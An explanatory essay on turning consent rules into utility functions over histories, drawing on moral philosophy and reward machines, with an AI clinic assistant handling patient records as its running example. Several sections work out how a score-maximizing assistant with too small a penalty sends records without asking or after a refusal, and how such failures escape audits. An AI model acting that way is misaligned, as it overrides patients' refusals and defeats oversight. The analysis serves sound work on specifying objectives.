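# Writing consent requirements as utility functions over histories

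## What consequentializing a consent requirement means

In consequentialist moral theories, an act is right or wrong according to how its outcome ranks against the outcomes of the other acts open to the agent. Utilitarianism, the best-known of these theories, ranks outcomes by total happiness. Many everyday moral rules are not stated as rankings of outcomes. For example, a surgeon may not operate on a competent adult who refuses, even if the operation would benefit the patient, and few people who accept that rule arrived at it by comparing outcomes. Philosophers have found, though, that they can often consequentialize such a rule, which means finding a ranking of outcomes on which choosing the highest-ranked outcome gives the same verdicts as the rule. Economists, decision theorists and people who specify the objectives of AI systems also use this technique, because they often need a moral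 rule in a form they can use in calculations.

A consent constraint is a rule that an agent may not do a given act to a person unless that person has validly agreed to it. Such rules are somewhat difficult to consequentialize, because whether an agent has followed one depends on what happened along the way and in what order.

Suppose an AI assistant at a clinic looks after a patient's records and may send them to a specialist only if she agrees. Sending the records adds 10 to the assistant's score. Asking her subtracts 1, for the time and bother, and she agrees with probability 0.6. Sending the records without her agreement also subtracts a penalty K, whose size is unspecified for now.

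In one possible history, the assistant asks, she agrees, and it sends the records. In another, it sends them without asking. The specialist has the records by evening either way, but the rule permits only the first history. A score that depends only on where the records end up gives both histories 10. If the score also subtracts 1 for asking, the forbidden history scores higher, 10 to 9. The gap is wider before the assistant knows her answer. With a 0.6 chance that she agrees, asking first scores 0.6 × 10 − 1 = 5 on average, against 10 for sending straight away. Without K, or something with the same effect, an assistant that maximizes its score would never ask.

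### The parts of a consent constraint

The definition packs in several conditions, and a utility function that drops one of them reproduces some other rule.

- The constraint protects a particular person, and only she (or someone with authority to speak for her) can lift it. Her doctor's approval does not count, and neither does the approval of nine other patients.
- It governs a particular act by a particular agent. If a receptionist posts the records without asking, the patient has a complaint against the receptionist, but the assistant has not broken its own rule.
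- Agreement has limits of scope. A yes to sending her heart scans for this referral does not cover her psychiatric notes, a different specialist, or another referral next year.
- Agreement has to come before the act. That she would probably have said yes is a prediction about her, so the 0.6 gives the assistant no partial licence: if it sends without asking, it breaks the rule even in the cases where she would have agreed. Her thanks the next day do not change that.
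- She can withdraw. If she says yes on Monday and changes her mind on Tuesday, sending on Wednesday is wrong, although the history contains a yes. The assistant therefore needs a consent record, a part of its state that stores who has agreed to what, within which limits, and whether the agreement still holds.
- The constraint creates no duty to seek agreement. An assistant that leaves the records where they are and never raises the matter has complied fully. It may have good reason to ask (the 10, for one), but that reason comes from somewhere else.

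A patient consents "validly" only if they understand the question and agree without deception or pressure. Otherwise, the constraint still applies.

### End state, history and outcome

The end state is how things stand when everything is over. A history is the whole sequence of actions and events that led there. Six histories of the records case are enough to show how far apart the two can come:

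| History | Where the records end up | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| She says yes; the assistant sends | With the specialist | Permitted |
| The assistant sends without asking | With the specialist | Forbidden |
| She says no; the assistant sends anyway | With the specialist | Forbidden |
| She says yes, then withdraws; the assistant sends | With the specialist | Forbidden |
| She says no; the assistant does nothing | At the clinic | Permitted |
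| The assistant never asks and does nothing | At the clinic | Permitted |

Four of these histories end with the records at the specialist's office, and only one of the four is permissible. A utility function that depends only on the records' location gives all four the same score. Adding details to the end state, such as the log entry or the patient's memory of the conversation, separates them as long as those traces are accurate. But people forget, and someone can edit a log, so a history with real consent and one with forged consent may end in exactly the same state, even though the rule treats them differently. A utility function over histories can score them differently because it assigns a number to each whole history.

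The economist and philosopher Amartya Sen distinguished between culmination and comprehensive outcomes in the theory of choice. A culmination outcome is what a person ends up with, regardless of how it came about, while a comprehensive outcome includes the process of choosing. Sen's *Maximization and the Act of Choice* (1997) argues that people's preferences may depend on that process, including on who does the choosing, and that a suitable account of maximizing can allow for this. For example, "the specialist has the records" is a culmination outcome, while "the specialist has the records because the assistant sent them after she agreed" is a comprehensive one.

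Moral philosophers who consequentialize use "outcome" in a sense at least as wide. Douglas Portmore's Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, *Consequentializing*, counts as an act's outcome everything that would be the case if the agent performed it, including the act itself. Brown's *Consequentialize This* (2011) takes the outcome to be an entire possible world. Consequentializing requires this wide sense because "the assistant sent the records without her agreement" must be part of the outcome before the outcome can be ranked lower for it.

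Contemporary consequentializers count an act among its own consequences, using what James Dreier calls a constitutive consequence. That someone has told a lie follows from her lying, though the lying does not cause it. Baumann, in *Going Algorithmic*, finds this wide sense intuitive enough and points to a precursor in G. E. Moore. It may still look like a trick, and an older proposal tried to avoid it by stretching the idea of a causal consequence. Andrew Oldenquist suggested in 1966 that lying is a consequence of speaking in a certain way, and speaking a consequence of intentions and bodily movements. Baumann thinks this comes close to redefining the word. The choice of label matters little for the consent rule, because the designer just needs to be able to score how an outcome was reached, and nothing in the idea of maximizing forbids that.

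A history is still narrower than an outcome, because it contains only what its author chose to describe. The outcome of sending a patient's records includes every fact about the case, such as whether she understood the question and whether her son pressured her to agree. If the history records only that she said "yes", no function over histories can distinguish a valid agreement from an invalid one.

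### What it takes to match the rule

Consequentializing a theory means finding a ranking of outcomes such that choosing the highest-ranked one gives the theory's own deontic verdicts, which are its judgments that acts are permitted, required or forbidden. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry illustrates this with the view that acts are right when they accord with God's will, and that God wills people to keep the Ten Commandments. The consequentialist counterpart ranks one outcome above another if and only if the agent refrains from violating the commandments in the first and violates them in the second. Lying and murder are still wrong, but no longer because they go against God's will. A strict consent rule can be consequentialized the same way, by ranking every history in which the assistant sends the records without standing agreement below every history in which it does not.

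Two theories are extensionally equivalent when they agree on the verdict for every act in every possible situation, even if their reasons differ. Dreier's Extensional Equivalence Thesis is that every plausible moral view is extensionally equivalent to some consequentialist theory. A utility function that agrees with the consent rule in a thousand ordinary cases but scores withdrawn consent as if it still held is not equivalent to the rule.

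The thesis lets theories differ on everything except their verdicts. Suikkanen, in *Consequentializing Moral Dilemmas*, notes that two equivalent theories may disagree about which things are good while agreeing about which acts are right. Brown illustrates the resulting worry with house painting. If he hires someone to paint his red house blue, and the painter builds an exact replica next door in blue, his own house is still red. In the same way, a consequentialist copy of a theory does not obviously turn the theory itself into a form of consequentialism. (Brown also offers the consequentializer a way out, which is to let "the good" mean whatever one ought to maximize.) A philosopher who wants to know what morality is made of should take the worry seriously, but someone who needs only the theory's verdicts can use the copy.

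### Who holds which position

Portmore (2007), in *Consequentializing moral theories*, argues that any plausible non-consequentialist theory can be consequentialized. He does not infer that the theories are all the same. He observes, in a passage quoted in Schroeder's *Consequentializing and Its Consequences*, that a utilitarian, a Kantian and a contractualist could agree on exactly which acts are permissible and still explain why differently. In the more recent *Deontology Is Compatible with Act-Consequentialism*, Portmore argues that the explanation can itself be Kantian. On his view, an agent ought to prefer the outcome in which she treats nobody as a mere means, because persons are owed respect. In the records example, the breach would rank low because of what the assistant's makers owe the patient.

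Dreier accepts the same equivalence but draws a much bolder conclusion by adding his Extensionality Thesis, that nothing about a moral view matters except its verdicts. If that is right, a rule and its consequentialist copy are one view in two notations, like a temperature in Celsius and in Fahrenheit, and the line between consequentialist and other theories matters little. His reason is that people have no firm notion of a good outcome apart from the notion of an outcome worth choosing. Schroeder replies that many deontologists do have one, since they think there is a general reason to promote welfare but that constraints limit how anyone may promote it. On this view, goodness is one contributor to what is worth choosing, and a worse outcome can be the right one to choose.

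That reply fits the consent case well. It is natural to think both that the patient would benefit if the specialist had the records and that the assistant must not send them. Dreier describes his reason as a suspicion, and Schroeder seems right that it needs more support than Dreier gives it.

Schroeder points out that Portmore's and Dreier's arguments cannot both succeed, though the two are often presented as allies. Portmore recommends the consequentialist version of a theory as more attractive than the original, but if Dreier is right, the two versions are the same theory.

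Brown is cited alongside them, perhaps partly because Portmore in 2007 credited him, Dreier and Jennie Louise with the line of thought that leads to Dreier's conclusion. But Brown's own paper argues for the opposite. He defines consequentialism as broadly as he can, as a claim about verdicts alone, and still proves that several familiar kinds of theory cannot be consequentialized. Citing all three for the claim that any moral rule can become a utility function therefore misrepresents Brown.

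Some of this dispute is about definitions. Brown requires a single ranking for all agents, while Portmore and Dreier let the ranking differ between agents, which brings back some of the theories that Brown excludes. The thesis also covers only "plausible" theories, and Dreier uses that word to exclude theories on which every available act is wrong. Baumann remarks that if consequentializers exclude theories this way too often, the thesis stops being interesting. The consent constraint would be hard to exclude as implausible because each of its parts is ordinary medical ethics, so a part with no consequentialist equivalent would be a problem for the thesis.

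### Three motives, and the one a designer has

Portmore's encyclopedia entry separates three reasons for consequentializing, and an objection to one of them often misses the others.

Earnest consequentializers, including Sen and Portmore, think consequentialism gets something right about how to act, and they want to keep it without utilitarianism's worst verdicts, such as a duty to lobotomize people if that would make them happier. They can accept losing a few of the original theory's verdicts if the result is more convincing overall. Notational consequentializers, such as Dreier and Louise, want to show that the distinction between consequentialist and non-consequentialist theories is empty, so they need the restated theory to match the original's verdicts exactly. Pragmatic consequentializers use the restatement as a tool. Seth Lazar, for example, holds a non-consequentialist theory but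 restates it in consequentialist form so that he can apply decision theory to cases where the facts are uncertain. He describes his interest as "purely instrumental".

A designer specifying an AI system's objective is in Lazar's position. A system that maximizes needs a number for each option, and the assistant has to choose before it knows whether the patient will say yes. The designer need not believe that consent matters because of how outcomes rank, and may well believe that outcomes rank as they do because consent matters. Critics have long complained that consequentialized theories are gimmicky because they relabel a wrong act as a bad result, and the encyclopedia entry notes that a pragmatic consequentializer can readily agree.

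The designer needs an equivalent for only one rule, whereas Lazar's fellow pragmatists, according to the entry, are committed to the Extensional Equivalence Thesis for every plausible theory. But the designer has less freedom to give up verdicts than a philosopher with an earnest motive, such as Portmore, who may give up an awkward verdict to get a more coherent theory. If the designer gives up the verdict on withdrawn consent, the assistant will send the records after the patient has told it to stop.

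Pragmatic consequentializing has its own drawbacks, which Schroeder thinks its advocates underrate. Mark Colyvan, Damian Cox and Katie Steele, who themselves consequentialize for practical purposes, concede that their models misrepresent or obscure a deontologist's reasons. Schroeder adds that the consequentialist form also skews how people use it, and his best evidence comes from health economics. In its simplest form, the disability-adjusted life year, a measure of a population's health, does not account for how health is distributed. Christopher Murray discussed at length whether to adjust it, cited much evidence that most people do care about distribution, and left distribution out because the basis for including it was contested. The measure could have included a term for distribution, but the version without one survived because it was the default.

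Schroeder's other example, which bears more directly on consent, concerns acts that are better but wrong, such as a doctor's vaccinating children in secret against their parents' wishes. He argues that this category disappears when a single ordering has to represent everything. The same problem arises in the records case. If K is 12, sending the records without asking scores 10 − 12 = −2, and asking the patient twice and hearing no both times also scores −2. The function therefore ranks breaching her consent equal to wasting a little of her time.

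## Writing the consent rule as a utility function over histories

Writing the function takes five steps. The designer lists the histories that the rule permits, includes the facts that matter to the rule in each act's outcome, keeps a consent record that stores those facts, sets the charge K for acts that the record does not cover, and checks the resulting scores against the rule. Whether the tie at K = 12 counts as a fault depends on how the designer carries out the second step.

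### Listing the permitted histories

*Limits to Verification and Validation of Agentic Behavior* (Jilk, 2016) gives a general way to state a rule of conduct without scores. A history is the sequence of an agent's actions and perceptions, and a rule amounts to a set G of "Good" histories, finished or still under way, within the set H of all possible histories. In the records case, G contains every history in which the assistant sends records only under an earlier agreement that covers the sending and that the patient has not withdrawn. G also contains the history in which the assistant never does anything.

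Jilk calls a rule trivial if G is empty or contains every history. He calls it viable if the agent can always keep to it, meaning that the blank history is Good and that from any Good history, whatever the agent perceives next, some action keeps the history Good. The consent rule is viable because the assistant can always leave the records at the clinic. But if the clinic also requires the assistant to send every urgent referral within a day, no action keeps the history Good when a patient with an urgent referral refuses, whatever the penalty.

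The consent rule also has a property that Jilk calls consequence-independence, which means that what the agent perceives after its last action doesn't affect whether the history is Good. The designer can therefore test a draft of the rule by taking any history in which the assistant's last action is sending the records, and changing only the patient's reaction afterwards. If that changes whether the history is Good, her thanks wrongly count as consent under the draft.

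A numerical function can also represent a set of histories. *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction* (2024) represents an obligation by a function that equals 1 when a history violates it. The paper divides norms into prohibitions, such as "Don't empty the apple orchard", and obligations, such as "Pay the cleaner in the next 30 steps". The consent rule is a prohibition that an earlier event can lift, so checking whether a history violates it requires searching back for the patient's most recent statement about consent. Jilk suggests that usually only the more recent part of a history affects whether an act is acceptable. That fits consent badly, since the patient's most recent statement may be three months old.

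### Building consent into the outcome

The move from a rule to a ranking goes back to James Dreier, who proposed in 1993 that we take whatever features of an action a theory treats as relevant and "build them into the consequences" (quoted in *Going Algorithmic*). If a theory forbids breaking promises, the consequentialist version counts "a promise has been broken" as a bad consequence. In the records case, the bad consequence is that the assistant sent the records without the patient's standing agreement.

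The recipe also leaves out anything the rule ignores. A designer might think a breach is less serious when the patient would probably have agreed, and so reduce the penalty. The function may still be reasonable, but it now reproduces a rule about probable consent.

Dreier's recipe specifies what to include in an outcome but not how to rank outcomes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry describes two ways to rank them. One, the Footian Procedure, named after the philosopher Philippa Foot, ranks the outcome of every act the theory permits above the outcome of every available alternative it forbids. If the theory holds that some acts are better than others, the procedure ranks their outcomes as better by the same degree. The ranking is guaranteed to match the theory's verdicts because it is built from them.

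The Coherentist Procedure holds fixed only that one act is morally better than another if and only if its outcome ranks higher. Judgments about acts and judgments about which outcomes the agent ought to prefer can both be revised until they fit together. In the entry's example, a theory implies that turning one's daughter in to the police is better than not doing so, but one's first judgment is that a parent ought to prefer the outcome in which the parent does not turn her in. Either the theory's verdict or that first judgment must be given up.

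The procedures differ over the tie at K = 12, where sending without asking scores −2 and so does asking twice and being refused both times. The Footian ranking only has to be right about alternatives open to the agent at the same moment. The assistant can choose to ask but not to be refused twice, so the tie doesn't make that ranking wrong. A coherentist would object that hardly anyone who compares the two outcomes thinks them equally bad, and would raise K until the scores agreed with that judgment.

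The Footian Procedure is right for a designer who wants only the consent rule, since the coherentist may give up the verdict on withdrawn consent. But the procedure only ranks the histories, and a ranking is not enough when the assistant cannot foresee the patient's answer. Suppose that K = 12 and that sending is worth 1.5 instead of 10. The ranking stays the same, from best to worst: sending with consent, doing nothing, asking in vain, sending without asking, and sending after a refusal. Yet the expected utility of asking is now 0.6 × 1.5 − 1 = −0.1, so the assistant never asks. Lazar brings in decision theory for such uncertain cases, and it requires the distances between the outcomes as well as their order.

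### Keeping a consent record

The system's state has to include the facts that Dreier's recipe puts into the outcome, in a form that a program can check. *Consent Chain Degradation in Embodied Multi-Agent Systems* (Haklidir, 2026) proposes such a form for robots that pass tasks to one another, as part of a framework called CoRVE. It represents each consent as a tuple of six fields, most of which also apply in the clinic.

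| Field | In CoRVE | In the records case |
|---|---|---|
| Person | The human who consents | The patient |
| Acts | Types of action she authorizes | Sending copies of documents |
| Scope | Rooms, zones or regions of the body | Her heart scans, to one named specialist |
| Time window | Start and end of validity | The 30 days of this referral |
| Exclusions | Actions she has explicitly not agreed to | Anything from her psychiatric notes |
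| Delegation | 1 if others may act on the consent, otherwise 0 | 0 |

The delegation field is 0 unless someone sets it to 1. Haklidir compares this default to the data minimization principle in the GDPR, the EU's data protection law. A designer who borrows the tuple should add a field for the agent who may act, because the consent rule protects a particular person against a particular agent and the tuple identifies only the person.

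A record is live for a given act at a given moment if it names the right person and agent, the act and its object fall within the record's acts and scope, the moment falls within its window, no exclusion applies, and the person has not withdrawn consent. If another system does the sending on the assistant's behalf, the delegation field must also be 1.

Scope and delegation matter most once several systems share the work. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (2026) warns that consent without a clearly defined scope can spread indefinitely, to parties whom the person never meant to authorize. Haklidir measures this spread as scope creep, the share of permissions at the end of a delegation chain that fall outside the original consent. Suppose the patient agreed to the sending of three heart scans, and a referral service two steps down the chain now holds permission for those scans and her psychiatric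 notes. One of its four permissions is outside her consent, so scope creep is 0.25. This measure works well enough as an alarm, but it would make a poor penalty. If she had agreed to the sending of 99 documents and the service also held permission for the notes, scope creep would be only 0.01, although the breach would be just as serious.

Another rule has to determine which events create a record. Legal and logical theory separates constitutive norms, which fix what counts as what ("signing this form counts as agreeing to the referral"), from regulative norms, which say what is obligatory, permitted or forbidden ("do not send without agreement"). *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2026) draws on both kinds. K enforces only the regulative norm, so if the clinic defines agreement too loosely, the assistant can score perfectly while treating patients badly.

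*Consent as a Foundation for Responsible Autonomy* (Singh, 2022) lists nine criteria for valid consent. One is that the consent is visible, meaning the person communicates it, and a record captures that directly. Another is that she meets legal conditions such as age, which a clinic can look up. The others include that nobody coerced or misled her, that she was mentally fit, that her relevant beliefs were true and that she was paying attention. A ticked box is weak evidence for any of those. Kadaboina (2026) reports in *Anumati* that at a consumer company where he had built a system to log every user's acceptance of every version of the terms of service, the median user spent under four seconds on the acceptance screen. How to set K when the record may be wrong is a separate problem, so the arithmetic below assumes the record is accurate.

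### Setting the charge

With the record in place, the utility function fits on one line. For a history h:

U(h) = 10 × D(h) − A(h) − K × V(h)

Here D(h) is 1 if the specialist receives the records and 0 if not, A(h) is the number of times the assistant asked, and V(h) is the number of sendings that no live record covered.

Neufeld (2022), in *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance*, points out that researchers who train agents by reward usually deter unethical choices with punishments, but have seldom discussed how to choose the punishments or where to apply them. Where to apply them is easy to get wrong. Suppose each of three documents is worth 10 and the assistant sends all three in one message without asking. If the penalty K is 12 and the designer applies it once per message, the assistant still scores 30 − 12 = 18. If the designer applies it once per document,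 the score is 30 − 36 = −6. The designer should apply the penalty to the same unit that earns the reward, which here is the document.

For the size of K, compare three plans.

- Sending at once scores 10 − K.
- Asking and respecting the answer still averages 5 (9 when she agrees, −1 when she refuses), whatever the size of K.
- Asking and sending regardless always earns 10 and always costs 1, and it incurs K in the 40% of cases in which she refuses. That averages 9 − 0.4K.

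Sending at once beats asking and sending regardless when 10 − K is greater than 9 − 0.4K, which means when K is below 5/3. Asking and sending regardless beats respecting the answer when 9 − 0.4K is greater than 5, which means when K is below 10. (Doing nothing scores 0, so it never comes first.)

| Plan | K = 1 | K = 5 | K = 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Send at once | **9** | 5 | −2 |
| Ask, then send regardless | 8.6 | **7** | 4.2 |
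| Ask, then respect the answer | 5 | 5 | **5** |

If K is below 5/3, the assistant sends the records without asking. If K is between 5/3 and 10, it asks, then sends the records whatever the patient says. Asking lowers its utility by 1 but gives it a 60% chance of avoiding the penalty. It respects a refusal only if K is above 10. The middle range is the dangerous one in practice, because an auditor who looked only at cases where patients agreed would find nothing wrong, so any test of K has to include refusals.

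In general, if sending gains g, asking loses c, and the patient agrees with probability p, the lower threshold is c/p and the upper one is g. The upper threshold doesn't depend on p because the assistant decides whether to defy a refusal after hearing it. By then it has already lost c, so it defies the refusal if g exceeds K. Making patients more likely to agree therefore doesn't make the assistant more likely to respect a refusal.

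K has to exceed the largest possible gain from sending. If an unusual case makes the specialist's opinion worth 25, then at K = 12 respecting the answer scores 14, asking and sending regardless scores 19.2, and the assistant goes back to ignoring refusals. One remedy, which *Going Algorithmic* gives for absolute bans, is to make the forbidden outcome infinitely bad, but that causes trouble as soon as the assistant is less than certain that it has consent. Another is to set K in each case to the gain plus a fixed margin, so that sending without consent always nets, say, −2. This works only if the designer counts everything that sending leads to, including any later reward for the patient's recovery.

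Neufeld avoids the problem differently, by giving the agent one objective for avoiding violations and another for its ordinary task, and reports that training works whatever the size of the punishment. The thresholds above arise because U(h) adds everything into a single total.

### Checking the verdicts

At K = 12 the histories score as follows.

| History | Score | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| She agrees; the assistant sends | 9 | Permitted |
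| The assistant never asks and does nothing | 0 | Permitted |
| She refuses; the assistant does nothing | −1 | Permitted |
| The assistant sends without asking | −2 | Forbidden |
| She refuses; the assistant sends anyway | −3 | Forbidden |
| She agrees, then withdraws; the assistant sends | −3 | Forbidden |

Every permitted history scores higher than every forbidden one, though in the closest case by only one point. For that to hold with at most one question, K must exceed 11, and each further question the assistant may ask raises this threshold by 1. At K = 12, asking twice in vain and then stopping therefore ties with sending without asking. The assistant's choices are correct at any K above 10. At 10.5, for example, it still prefers asking (5) to sending at once (−0.5), and it stops when she refuses, since sending would then lose half a point. But the scores at 10.5 would mislead anyone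 who used them to grade assistants, because one that sent without asking would score higher (−0.5) than one that asked, was refused and stopped (−1).

The table also shows a mismatch that no value of K removes. The rule allows the assistant to never raise the matter, but an assistant that always picks the highest-scoring plan will ask, because asking averages 5 and doing nothing scores 0. If "permissible" means "highest-ranked", the function forbids doing nothing. This happens because U(h) combines the consent rule with two other concerns, the value of the referral and the patient's time. The rule alone corresponds to −K × V(h), which gives 0 to every history without a breach and leaves the assistant free to choose among them. To check whether the function matches the rule, a designer should test that term by itself.

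Checking every history by hand works only because the example is so small. Jilk proves that no automatic procedure can decide, for every possible agent, whether it will always stay within a given set of Good histories, provided the set is viable and not trivial. A proof may still be possible for a particular agent, but he expects it to be hard for systems that learn, since it would have to cover everything they might learn from.

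### Adding withdrawal

Suppose the patient agrees on Monday and telephones on Tuesday to change her mind. The simplest way to record this would be to delete Monday's entry, but deletion damages the record. If the assistant had sent one scan on Monday afternoon, with her full agreement, the history would afterwards appear to contain a breach. *Stored Is Not Supported* (2026), on the memory of AI agents, proposes handling a revocation as a new, versioned entry that leaves the earlier history as it was. The consent record then looks like this:

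| Entry | Time | Content |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Monday, 9:00 | Patient agrees: heart scans, one named specialist, 30 days, no psychiatric notes, no delegation |
| 2 | Tuesday, 16:00 | Patient withdraws entry 1 |

A record now counts as live or not depending on the time of sending. It is live for a sending on Monday at 14:00, which incurs no penalty, but not for one on Wednesday. At K = 12, sending on Wednesday scores −2, counting from that point on, and leaving the records alone scores 0, so the assistant stops. Without entry 2, sending on Wednesday would score 10, and the assistant would send.

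Kadaboina uses a similar append-only chain, in which each entry points back to the one before, for agents that accept the usage terms of other agents' services. One safety property he verifies by computer is that no call to a service occurs unless at least one entry in the chain records full or conditional acceptance. That property alone would be too weak for consent, because a yes that was later withdrawn would still satisfy it. The check has to look at the latest entry about the act in question.

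CoRVE gives each consent an end date but does not yet model withdrawal. Haklidir acknowledges this and notes that the GDPR requires consent to be withdrawable at any time. He says the obstacle is notifying a chain of systems fast enough. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* raises the same difficulty for software agents: when someone revokes consent partway through a task that one agent has handed to another, the revocation may not reach everyone cleanly. If the patient had allowed delegation and the assistant had passed the scans to a courier service on Tuesday morning, entry 2 alone would not stop the delivery. The designer would have to add a recall message and decide whether a delivery made before that message arrives counts as a breach.

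### Reward machines

Most methods for training an agent by reward assume a Markov reward, one that depends only on the current state and action. The consent rule does not fit that assumption if the state describes only the clinic. On Wednesday the records are in the same place and the assistant has the same options whether or not the patient called on Tuesday, but sending them should score 10 in one case and 10 − K in the other.

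In *Reward Machines*, Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues (2020) solve this kind of problem with a small finite automaton that runs alongside the environment. It has a starting state, a rule for moving between states when certain events occur, and a rule for how much reward to give in each state. A labelling function identifies which events have just occurred. In one example, a robot has to fetch coffee and deliver it to an office. Reaching the office earns nothing in the machine's first state, but collecting the coffee moves the machine to a second state, in which reaching the office earns a reward of 1.

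A machine for the records case needs two working states, one for when the assistant has live consent and one for when it does not.

| Current state | Event | Next state | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| No live consent | The assistant asks | No live consent | −1 |
| No live consent | The patient agrees | Live consent | 0 |
| No live consent | The assistant sends | Finished | 10 − K |
| Live consent | The patient withdraws | No live consent | 0 |
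| Live consent | The assistant sends | Finished | 10 |

The reward now depends only on the clinic's state, the machine's state and the current action. Toro Icarte and colleagues show that a task with a reward machine is equivalent to an ordinary Markov one whose states pair an environment state with a machine state. Any policy gets the same expected reward in both, so standard training methods apply unchanged. *Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines* (2025) describes the machine as holding just enough memory to make the reward Markovian again. It also notes that the original version gives only fixed rewards, so a referral whose value varied at random would need the stochastic kind. For an assistant that sees only messages and files, the labels can come from observations alone, according to *Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory*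 (2026), and the problem is still Markovian if the machine's state captures everything relevant in the past.

Writing the rule this way requires decisions that the verbal version leaves open. For example, the table above doesn't give a reward for the case where the patient withdraws consent in the same step as the assistant sends, so the designer has to add a line for it. Training also usually discounts later rewards, which raises the lower threshold. If asking delays the sending by one step and each step shrinks rewards by a tenth, asking and then sending regardless of the answer averages −1 + 0.9 × (10 − 0.4K) = 8 − 0.36K. The assistant then skips asking at any K below about 3.1, up from 5/3 without discounting. The upper threshold stays at 10, because sending after a refusal still compares 10 − K with 0.

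Finer scopes need more states. With three documents and two possible recipients, the patient can grant or withhold six permissions separately, which makes 2⁶ = 64 combinations. That number is easy to store, but it doubles with every permission added, so a hospital would include the consent record itself in the state and compute the reward from it.

Toro Icarte and colleagues also use the machine to speed up training. After each step, the learner learns from its actual experience and from those the same step would have produced in the machine's other states. An assistant that sends records with consent and earns 10 also learns that sending them without consent would have earned −2, so it can discover the penalty without committing a breach.

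These machines can handle only histories that regular expressions can tell apart, so they can't express some consent rules, such as those that depend on an unlimited running count. They also depend on the labelling function. If a patient says "do whatever you think best" and the function labels that as agreement, the machine moves to live consent and the assistant receives its 10.

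## Setting the penalty when consent is uncertain

Suppose the assistant asks the patient whether it may send her records to the specialist, and she answers, "Do whatever you think best." She may mean yes, or she may only want the conversation to end. A penalty of K = 12 suits an assistant that knows which she means, but this one doesn't, so let q be the probability that her reply is not consent.

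### Asking again

The assistant has already spent 1 on the first question and cannot get it back. Let K be 100, and suppose a second, plainer question would settle the matter for another 1. The assistant now has three options.

- If it sends the records now, it earns 10 and pays the penalty with probability q, which averages 10 − 100q.
- If it asks again, it pays 1 and then earns 10 only if she does agree. That averages −1 + 10(1 − q), or 9 − 10q.
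- If it drops the matter, it scores 0.

| Option | q = 0.5% | q = 5% | q = 50% | q = 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Send now | **9.5** | 5 | −40 | −85 |
| Ask again | 8.95 | **8.5** | **4** | −0.5 |
| Drop the matter | 0 | 0 | 0 | **0** |

Sending beats asking again only if q is below 1/90, or about 1.1%. Between 1/90 and 0.9, the assistant asks again. Above 0.9, a yes is so unlikely that the question is not worth asking. If the assistant couldn't ask again, it would choose between sending and dropping the matter, and would send at any q below 10%. Being able to ask at a small loss of utility therefore lowers the threshold for sending to about a ninth of what it would otherwise be.

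In general, if sending adds g to utility and asking subtracts c, the assistant sends when q is below c/(K − g) and asks when q is between that limit and 1 − c/g. At K = 12 the first limit is 1/2, so an assistant that respects every clear refusal would still send the records when consent was only slightly more likely than not. Testing K only on clear answers would not reveal this.

The formula also gives K from the largest doubt the clinic will tolerate before the assistant has to ask. A limit of 1% gives K = 10 + 1/0.01 = 110, and a limit of 0.1% gives K = 1,010. These figures assume that the assistant estimates q correctly. If its estimates are ten times too low, K must be 1,010 for the assistant to ask whenever the true doubt exceeds 1%.

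In hindsight, asking again is never the best choice. If she meant yes, sending at once would have scored 1 more, and if she meant no, dropping the matter would have saved 1. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* describes a case from Frank Jackson with the same structure. Jill, a doctor, has three drugs for a patient's minor skin complaint. Drug A will very likely relieve it without curing it. One of drugs B and C will cure it completely and the other will kill him, but she cannot tell which is which. She should prescribe drug A, although she knows that one of the others would be better. Drug A and the second question are the best choices only when the agent averages over what it doesn't know, since no ranking of finished histories puts either first.

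The second question may not settle whether the patient consents. Suppose a patient who does not consent still gives an answer that sounds like yes one time in ten, and the assistant can ask only once more. Asking then has an expected utility of 9 − 19q. The assistant sends at once if q is below 1/81, almost the same limit as before, but it now gives up when q is above 0.47 instead of 0.9.

What q measures depends on what consent is. If consent is a state of mind, q is the chance that she is unwilling, whatever she said, but if it is something people communicate, q is the chance that her words don't amount to a yes. Renée Jorgensen Bolinger takes the second view in *Moral Risk and Communicating Consent* (2019). She argues that consent is useful partly because it lets people enter dealings that would otherwise be too morally risky, which it can do only if the other party can tell whether they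 have it. On her account, communicating consent is enough to give it, but there are strict limits on what behaviour may count as communicating it. This view suits an assistant, which can judge what a reply conveys much better than what a patient privately wants. Tom Dougherty adds a duty of due diligence to make sure that the other person has unmistakably agreed. The limit of 1/90 is one way to quantify that duty.

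### What a finite penalty trades away

A finite penalty K fails once the gain g exceeds it, unless the designer sets K to g plus a fixed margin. With a margin of 90, the assistant asks again whenever its doubt q is above 1/90, whatever the gain. A patient nobody can reach gets less protection, because the assistant can then only send or drop the referral, and it sends when q is below g/(g + 90). That threshold is 10% for an ordinary referral worth 10 and 90% for one worth 810.

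Small benefits can also outweigh the penalty if there are enough of them. Suppose the clinic receives 10,000 unclear replies a year, each with q = 0.8%. At K = 100, sending at once has an average utility of 9.2 and asking again has 8.92, so the assistant sends every time. This spares 10,000 patients a second question, but about 80 of them have their records sent without their consent.

Woodcock (2023), in *Would a Viable Consent App Create Headaches for Consequentialists?*, examines a much more serious version of this trade. Real consent apps record a couple's agreement before sex, but either person may withdraw consent later, and the apps cannot guarantee that nobody was coerced. Woodcock imagines an app without these faults that takes eleven minutes to use immediately before sex and prevents at least five sexual assaults a month. He predicts that most people would still reject a general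 expectation of using it. If so, they accept that avoiding some amount of inconvenience justifies allowing five assaults a month. Woodcock doesn't share this judgment, and he bases his prediction on people's reactions to milder proposals, such as affirmative consent policies, rather than on a survey.

A function that adds everything up must agree with that judgment once there are enough users. A million uses a month would take up about 21 years of people's time, and whatever finite penalty the designer puts on an assault, the time taken up by enough uses will outweigh it. Alastair Norcross, a consequentialist, accepts this kind of result in principle. He holds that it is permissible to kill an innocent person to spare enough people a headache, and he points out that hardly anyone thinks a national speed limit of 50 miles an hour is obligatory, although it would save lives.

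Woodcock concedes the principle but thinks consequentialists draw the wrong practical lesson from it. Following John Stuart Mill, he argues that people need to be able to count on their basic protections, so a society does better if it doesn't decide case by case whether to uphold them. Sexual violence leaves women in constant fear, whereas higher speed limits don't do that to any one group. Consequentialists may therefore have reason to want a stricter constraint than common sense now recognises.

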